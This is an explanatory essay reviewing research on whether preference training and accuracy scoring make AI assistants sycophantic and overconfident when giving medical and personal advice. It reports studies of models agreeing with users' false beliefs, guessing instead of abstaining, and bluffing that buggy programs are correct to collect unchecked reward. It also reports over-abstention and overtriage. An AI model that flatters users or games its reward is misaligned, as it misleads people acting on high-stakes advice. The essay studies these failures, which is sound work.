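# Whether training AI to give confident, helpful answers produces predictable errors in high-stakes advice

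## What the claim says and what would count as a predictable error

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. People now ask these assistants questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend, such as whether a symptom can wait, whether to sign a contract or whether to leave a job. The companies that build the assistants train them partly on whether people approve of an answer and whether a grader marks it correct. Some researchers argue that a model trained this way will tend to agree with the person asking, guess when it should admit it doesn't know, and sound surer than the evidence allows. If they are right, someone who knew how the model was trained could predict where its advice would go wrong. Other researchers attribute the errors to missing knowledge or chance, or find that the models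 are too cautious.

Suppose a man has had a tight feeling in his chest since dinner. He tells an AI assistant that it is probably indigestion and asks it to confirm this. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* that chest pain and chest tightness occur in both minor and severe conditions. His message leaves out most of what would tell them apart: whether the pain spreads to his arm, whether he is sweating, and whether he has a heart condition. The assistant could agree with him, ask about those things first, or send him to an emergency department. If it agrees and he is having a heart attack, that one exchange would not show why the advice went wrong. Perhaps the model echoed his guess because its training favoured agreement. Perhaps it would have reassured anyone who gave so short a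 description, or would have sent him to hospital if he had submitted the same message again.

### The stages of training

A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to increase, and an assistant is trained in several stages with different objectives. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text, and its score improves as its predictions match that text more closely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

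Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant. In one common procedure, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a numerical score, called a reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula, in which raters choose an answer with reward *a* over one with reward *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal rewards mean an even split, and with a gap of 1, raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The formula has no separate term for truth, which affects the reward only so far as raters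 recognise and prefer it, and agreement with the user also raises the reward if raters prefer that.

Some tasks allow a more direct signal because a program can check the result, as when unit tests check code or a proof checker checks a proof. Reinforcement learning on such tasks raises the share of answers marked correct. Whether it also encourages guessing depends on how the grader scores an abstention, which can be declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for the missing information. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular tests of language models give an abstention zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

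Abstaining more often can make a model much safer while barely changing its accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

### How advice differs from a quiz

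High-stakes advice is advice a person may act on, where a mistake can do serious or irreversible harm and the asker often cannot check the answer. A quiz usually counts all wrong answers equally, but in medicine the harm depends on whether the error makes the asker less cautious or more cautious than the facts warrant. Clinicians call a recommendation undertriage if it is less urgent than the case requires and overtriage if it is more urgent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks as asymmetric because undertriage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overtriage mainly increases the use of health services.

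Suppose that missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. The trip is then worth making whenever the chance of a heart attack exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the man's chance is 5%, "it is probably indigestion" is true, but "so you can stay at home" is bad advice. A test that scores only the diagnosis would miss this error.

The asker also leaves things out. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, gave five models 100 short scenarios about matters such as ending a relationship, quitting a job or investing an inheritance. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its responses, whereas DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more in 61%. These are older models and the study is small, but the difference suggests that models vary in how readily they answer without asking questions, and that a short message does not force them to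 do so.

*Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* (2025) argues that language models are dependable where people can check the output before acting on it, but that in high-stakes decisions the outcome often becomes known too late to undo the damage. It also describes a trap in which a person settles on an early impression, an agreeable model echoes it, and the person grows more confident. The man with chest pain is vulnerable to this because a reassuring answer removes his reason to seek a second opinion.

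### Three senses of "predictable"

Random error varies between repeated attempts and favours no direction, whereas systematic error is predictable. "Predictable" can mean at least three things: the same mistake recurs when the question is asked again, mistakes lean in one direction, or mistakes cluster under conditions known in advance. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

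Recurrence is the easiest to test. Xiao and colleagues put 150 respiratory questions to three assistants twice, in separate conversations days apart, and had physicians judge the answers. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. These percentages include questions that a model got right both times, so they do not measure how often a mistake recurs. However, ChatGPT-5.5's first answer was unacceptable for 18 questions, and its two answers were inconsistent for only nine. If "consistent" means that the physicians' verdict stayed the same, at least nine of the 18 failures recurred. Greater consistency does not necessarily reduce errors. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, an evaluation with Japanese symptom descriptions, settings that made the model's output nearly deterministic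 improved reproducibility, but the model still undertriaged cases with urgent warning signs.

Whether two errors count as the same mistake depends on how they are described. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Each answer is a hallucination, a plausible and confidently stated falsehood. The dates look random, but the model made the same error each time by failing to abstain. Much of the disagreement over whether models err predictably depends on which of these descriptions a study uses.

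Showing that errors lean in one direction is harder than it sounds. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, it underestimated the urgency in 52% of responses to clear emergencies and overestimated it in 65% of responses to clear nonurgent cases. The emergency figure rests on only two clinical scenarios. Urgency was also rated on a four-step scale, so errors on top-step cases could only be too low and errors on bottom-step cases could only be too high. Neither percentage can therefore show a general lean towards reassurance or alarm, and together they look more like a pull towards the middle.

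The direction of the error may also depend on the asker. Sycophancy means endorsing what the asker believes or wants when the facts or sound judgement contradict it. After their models gave a first answer, Cahyono and Subramanian demanded agreement, sometimes as a person who wanted to go ahead and sometimes as one who did not. Most models moved towards the wish the person had stated. A model that does this would make a hopeful asker less cautious and a frightened one more cautious. Across askers of both kinds, overcautious and undercautious answers could be equally common, even though every error was predictable from the question.

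In the ChatGPT Health test, some versions of a case included reassurance from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were both reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without the reassurance and 13.3% with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect in clear cases. Of the 40 shifts in borderline cases, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the reassurance makes a shift more likely but does little to predict its direction. Because the reassurance came from family or friends, the result bears only indirectly on a man who offers the diagnosis himself.

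### Two models, each wrong 30% of the time

Two hypothetical models answer yes-or-no questions, each with an error rate of 30%. The first errs independently, with a 30% chance of being wrong each time it answers any question. The second is always wrong on the same 30% of the questions and always right on the rest. A single round of testing would give them about the same score.

If each model answers every question 11 times and we take the majority answer, the independent model fails only if at least six answers are wrong, which has a probability of about 8%. The other model gives the same answer to a question all 11 times, so its error rate stays at 30%.

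Statisticians describe this difference with bias and variance. Bias is the part of a model's error that remains when its repeated answers are averaged, and variance is the part due to those answers differing from one another. Score a correct answer 0 and a wrong one 1. The independent model averages 0.3 on every question, which gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other model has an average squared bias of 0.30 and no variance. Squared bias and variance add up to the total error, which is 0.30 for both models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of decomposition to real models. They asked one fixed model the same question many times, whereas the classical method retrains the model each time. When they averaged repeated answers from o4-mini on a test of difficult science questions, variance was inversely proportional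 to the number of answers and bias did not change.

Real models fall between the two imaginary ones. Their error rate differs from question to question, so voting helps on some questions and hurts on others. If a model is wrong 60% of the time on a question, a majority vote of 11 answers is wrong about 75% of the time. The man with chest pain gets only one answer, so variance can harm him just as bias can, and the distinction matters less to him than to someone trying to fix the model.

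A large bias would not by itself show that the training objective is at fault. A model that learned an outdated drug dose in pretraining, for example, may repeat it on every attempt even if raters' preference for agreement played no part. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. The claim about confident, helpful answers concerns the second.

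### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of weather forecasting, in which it should rain on 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and 180 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 140 (70%) are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This overconfidence is a systematic error even when the wrong answers follow no pattern.

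A model can make either kind of mistake and still be well calibrated. Both imaginary models would be calibrated if they attached 70% confidence to every answer, but that figure would not help a reader tell which answers to distrust from the model with fixed errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated, which raises the question of how later training stages affect calibration.

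### Where the views part

There are four main views of where the errors come from. The first is that the rewards used in training cause them. On this view, rewarding approval teaches a model to agree and rewarding correct answers teaches it to guess, so its advice errs in predictable directions. The second is that most errors come from missing facts, which the model never learned or the asker never supplied. The third is that errors on difficult tasks mostly vary from one attempt to the next, with no stable direction. The fourth is that training also makes models too cautious, so they warn, refuse or refer people elsewhere when a plain answer would be more useful.

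More than one of these could be true of the same model, but experiments can tell them apart. They can test whether the man gets the same reassurance if he asks again, and whether the advice changes if he leaves out his guess about indigestion or adds that the pain has spread to his arm. Over many such cases, they can also show whether the mistakes tend to keep people at home or send them to hospital. The claim about training depends most on whether the mistakes change when developers alter the reward but leave the model's knowledge as it was, which is also the hardest question to test.

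## The case that rewarding approval teaches agreement

This argument assumes only that raters tend to choose an answer that shares someone's false belief over one that corrects it, which they may do without disliking the truth. A reward model fitted to those choices scores answers higher for agreeing, and training on that reward can turn the raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the AI to agree.

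Shapira and colleagues have worked out mathematically how rewarding approval teaches agreement. They consider only prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, so their analysis doesn't cover mistakes that a model makes without any hint from the user.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Suppose the man with chest pain wrongly believes he has indigestion, and raters compare a reply that agrees with him with one that corrects him. If 62% choose the agreeing reply, the reward model has to score it about 0.5 higher than the correction to reproduce that split, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62. The reward gap is the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for corrections.

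Agreement can win most comparisons without having a higher average reward than correction. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than that of correction because the formula assigns a very low score to an answer that loses so often. How often raters pick the agreeable answer is therefore only a rough guide to what training will do.

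Each prompt has its own gap, so the gap can be positive for two people who take opposite sides of the same issue. Balancing the data between the two sides would not remove it. Nor would collecting more labels, because averaging reduces mistakes that differ from rater to rater but preserves a lean that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, but they present this as a hypothesis and offer no data.

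### How training turns the gap into behaviour

In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. It then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer earns 0.5 more reward than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 4.

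Their main theorem gives the effect on any behaviour that can be scored from an answer. Call the score g, and let g be 1 if the answer agrees with the mistaken user and 0 if it corrects the user. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than corrections. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards.

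For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in average weight between agreeing answers and corrections, where p is the starting rate of agreement. When optimisation is weak, the formula simplifies further:

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

This is the reward-gap condition. Under weak optimisation, a positive gap raises agreement and a negative gap lowers it.

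Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extreme rewards can shift a model away from the kind of answer that earns more on average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections earn 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time. Agreement then earns 0.7 more on average. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, the rate rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2, because the rare excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers. Similarly, a few very persuasive agreeing answers can outweigh a large number of decent corrections.

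### Why uncertain models shift most

Now suppose every agreeing answer earns 1.0 and every correction earns 0.5. The formula gives these rates of agreement after training:

| Agreement before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% |

The reward gap is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the model that starts at 30% and about 0.02 for the model that starts at 2%. If a model nearly always corrects a particular mistake, there are few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

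The argument therefore predicts that sycophancy will grow most, in percentage points, on questions where the model was already unsure. A user who misstates the capital of France should still get a correction. The man with chest pain is in a worse position, because his short message fits several explanations and the starting model would probably give a mixture of answers. The model that starts at 2% changes more in proportion, however, with its rate of agreement growing more than sixfold at β = 4. That increase could matter a great deal if the mistake is a missed heart attack.

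Missing knowledge would also concentrate errors on questions where the model is unsure, but it would not by itself make those errors follow the user's guess. A model that simply didn't know the cause of the pain would be no more likely to say "indigestion" to a man who suggested it than to one who suggested a pulled muscle.

### Measuring the gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a cue such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to correct any error. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

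Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction earned more on most prompts, and weak optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those. Whether agreement rises overall depends on how many prompts reward it more, how large the reward differences are, and how unsure the model is on each prompt.

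They also used best-of-N to check whether the gap predicts behaviour. In this method, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, a model that agrees 30% of the time would return an agreeing answer 94% of the time with N = 8, because only one of the eight answers needs to agree. A model that agrees 2% of the time would return an agreeing answer 15% of the time.

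As N grew, the rate of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. This pattern was almost guaranteed mathematically, because the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers. It could still have failed to appear, because Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on answers written to order by one model and then selected among the ordinary answers of another. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before, but they compared only one pair of models. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, blaming too much weight on short-term user feedback.

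Shapira and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theorem describes ideal optimisation, and the link from raters to rewards assumes unlimited comparison data, but real training only approximates these conditions. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models than the three tested. The instructions used to produce the answers may also have changed their style, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging or assertive prose. The test did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing would not be a factual error.

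Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer reward models, including the top one in a standard ranking, and found that sycophancy persisted. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity reduced their biases about length and hedging but did not work for sycophancy, which may be harder to separate from the qualities that make an answer good.

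The covariance theorem applies equally to sounding sure. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of wrong answers, and all five reward models scored the versions without the hedge higher. When the hedge was added to correct answers instead, the models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average. A model trained on such rewards would learn to drop its caveats whether or not its answer was likely to be right.

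### Do raters favour agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had compared for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the workers' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

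Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the raters preferred. They also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the raters' preference for agreement was mild.

A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that raters sometimes choose agreement because they cannot tell that it is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote persuasive answers endorsing each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably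 as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues ranked misconceptions as harder when Claude 2 assigned them a higher probability of being true. The hardest were therefore those the model was least able to recognise as errors, and the reward also favoured correcting these least. If this holds more widely, the two effects would compound, because the reward for correction would be weakest on the questions where training can most easily change the model's answers.

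Shapira and colleagues suggest two further reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer a supportive answer that spares the user embarrassment, even when she knows the user's belief is false, or she may hold the same false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture this but do not test it.

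In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reanalysed three sets of human comparisons of AI answers and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from competing models. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used, crowd-workers judge answers as if they had written the request. Community Alignment samples raters from five countries to capture a range of values.

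People preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 in Community Alignment. That order fits the conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own beliefs, as Chatbot Arena voters are the most likely to do. But the overall margin was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in their questions and instructions.

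High stakes had no consistent effect on the margin. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Predicting how a model would treat a risky decision would therefore require knowing whose ratings had trained it.

These results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery, but they do not rule out that rewarding approval teaches agreement. If most users in the data are right, a model rewarded for agreeing with them may learn to agree with users who are wrong as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train models on the human comparisons to test it.

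In personal advice, raters seem to reward a sympathetic manner more than acceptance of the user's story. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. If a woman asks whether to leave her job because her manager hates her, a model trained on these ratings might answer more warmly, but the data give no direct reason to expect it to accept her account of the manager more readily.

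### Replacing human raters with AI

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback that does not come from human raters. But evidence so far suggests that AI raters can prefer agreement more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic of two answers about 50% of the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did.

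Telling an AI rater to avoid sycophancy may not stop it from favoring sycophantic answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, a Google model that was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

The way graders define good behaviour can encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking instructions for 20 values that they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of training, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases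 on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it was small, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

### Yes-men in human organisations

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes a similar problem among employees at firms that evaluate workers subjectively. For example, an analyst might have to estimate the value of a project. Her manager cannot see how hard she works and does not know the true value, so he compares her estimate with his own rough impression and pays her more if they are close.

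Paying an analyst to match her manager's impression works well if she has no idea what he thinks. Her best guess at his impression is then her best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to research carefully. Suppose, however, that her research suggests £10 million and she hears that he has £14 million in mind. She can earn more by reporting a figure between the two, which makes her report less useful to him. In Prendergast's model, this pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate effort, and it can arise even if the manager isn't vain and the analyst isn't dishonest. A firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers have no reason to adjust their reports toward what their managers think.

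An assistant trained on approval faces a comparable reward, and askers often hint at what they think in the question itself, as when the man writes that his pain is probably indigestion. The comparison is closest when the person who asks also rates the answer, and looser when a paid rater judges a stranger's conversation, because agreeing with the stranger may mean disagreeing with the rater. Another difference is that Prendergast's workers respond deliberately to their pay, while in RLHF the reweighting can produce the same slant without any such motive.

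Advisers can slant their recommendations even when they want almost the same things as the person they advise. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects. The decision-maker can reject them all, and the two differ only in that the adviser gives no weight to the benefit of doing so. Under some conditions, the adviser recommends whichever project looks better to the decision-maker, even when another would be better for both.

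### Agreement before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) directly challenges this argument. It examines three model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. The paper compares versions from before and after preference training, the stage that uses comparisons between answers. This stage comes just after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate curated examples of good answers.

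Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. On every test, the models' sycophancy scores at that stage were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average in those four. On a test built largely from requests for personal advice, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to about 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after preference training. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers to medical and mathematical questions under pressure, preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic.

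The mixed results are compatible with the covariance theorem, which allows preference training to move agreement in either direction. They fit less well with the stronger claim that raters' approval is the main source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier training stages probably contributed. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a later training stage that rewarded answers a program could verify, and raters' approval does not explain that increase.

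Yang and colleagues attribute the agreement more to developers' choices of training data than to raters' preferences. But the three model families they tested are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a company that optimised harder against a biased reward model could see a larger effect. Their results also do not show why the curated examples taught agreement. If the people who wrote or selected those examples favoured agreeable answers, approval had already shaped the model before any rater compared two of its replies.

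## The case that rewarding correct answers teaches confident guessing

A model can learn to give confident wrong answers even if nobody rewards it for agreeing with users. Suppose a woman asks it whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and gives no hint of the answer she expects. From what the model has learned, "yes, it's safe" has a 60% chance of being right. If training or testing counts only correct answers, giving that answer scores better on average than saying it doesn't know and suggesting she ask a pharmacist.

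### Why guessing pays

Under the usual grading rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to this kind of grader, however unsure the model is. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, with 1 chance in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the average score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

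Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. A guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

Here is what the rule implies for the woman's question, where p is 60%:

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) | Average score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
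| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving the model t points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. If t is 0.75, the model does better by abstaining than by making a guess that is 60% likely to be correct, which scores 0.6 on average.

For the man with chest pain, the earlier 50-to-1 weighting makes L equal to 50, so the assistant should tell him to stay at home only if that advice is more than 98% likely to be right.

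The penalty can also depend on which answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant loses 9 points for wrongly calling the drugs safe and 1 point for wrongly calling them dangerous. It then needs 90% confidence to reassure the woman but only 50% to warn her. If it is 60% confident that the drugs are safe, it should do neither and send her to the pharmacist.

The threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. If a model is 80% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it will answer when L is 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

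### Which way the guesses lean

The argument implies that models will answer when they should abstain, but not that every guess will be reassuring. Whether a guess reassures or alarms depends on which answer is most likely. If 100 men give similar short descriptions of chest pain and five of them are having heart attacks, a model that cannot tell them apart scores best by telling all 100 that it is something minor. It is right 95 times, and all five of its errors are missed heart attacks.

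This result comes from arithmetic, not a study of real patients, and it would change if emergencies were more common in the training cases than in ordinary life. But it shows how accuracy scoring could produce dangerous reassurance about rare, serious conditions, even without any preference for pleasing the person asking. Unlike sycophancy, this error would affect a man who offered no diagnosis as much as one who suggested indigestion.

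### Testing the scoring rule on four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them consistent, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

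The safeguard cut errors in all four models, but it also threw away some correct answers:

| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The percentage of wrong answers for each model is its accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty per wrong answer, so rounding may shift the figures slightly. The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would still reject the check every time.

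Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, a format they call an open rubric. The safeguard now raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The result at zero penalty is less informative, because abstaining is pointless there and they replaced the check with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

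Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75% at a penalty of 3, or above 90% at a penalty of 9, and the models were right less often than that on the questions they chose to answer. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

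Instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses. With no scoring rubric in the question, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. It also overtook o4-mini in accuracy, where o4-mini had led only because it guessed more often.

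The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. It doesn't show that such scores taught the models to guess, because it involved no training and the models already differed in how often they abstained. With no rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, while each of the other three abstained on less than a tenth.

### Does a test score become a training signal?

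The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to training. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and its score is not necessarily the reward used to train them. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so models keep habits that raise those scores. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations, so it most resembles advice, but its marking scale could still score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

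Some training does use the score directly. *TruthRL* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward treats abstention as an error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that the large companies have not documented the reward functions of their leading reasoning models, so outsiders cannot tell how far this applies to those companies' assistants.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what happens when the score is the reward. In one task, a model judges whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns r points only if the input works. If it answers "correct", it earns b points with no check. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is therefore a bluff that always earns b points. If the model finds a working input with probability p, reporting the bug earns pr points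 on average, so bluffing should spread when b is larger than pr.

The researchers trained small models in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. The unchecked answer never became dominant when the checked one had a higher average reward at the start. In six of the seven set-ups, the unchecked answer became dominant once its average reward was sufficiently higher. Raising the reward for finding bugs too far caused the opposite error. When the average reward for reporting a bug was three times that for bluffing, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

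In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving that answer, so missing knowledge cannot explain the change. However, the experiment used small models and rewards designed to encourage bluffing. It shows that this kind of training can teach bluffing, but not how often commercial training does.

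In the mathematics set-up, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". At first, the model solved about 70% of the problems it attempted. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, it ended up attempting no more than a fifth of the problems, so it probably could have solved many of those it skipped. The threshold formula describes a model that decides question by question, but training can push a model towards abstaining on almost every question.

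Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in ten ordinary assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. When they paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one, this measure favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models could partly distinguish the two kinds of question, but their threshold for answering was too low. Training on accuracy would produce such a threshold, but the study didn't compare the models with versions from before post-training, so the low threshold could have another cause.

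### Objections to changing the scores

Newer models already abstain more, even though most benchmarks still reward guessing. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a company can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. Their argument still holds as a claim about incentives, since a developer who reduces guessing loses points on the tests that customers and competitors watch.

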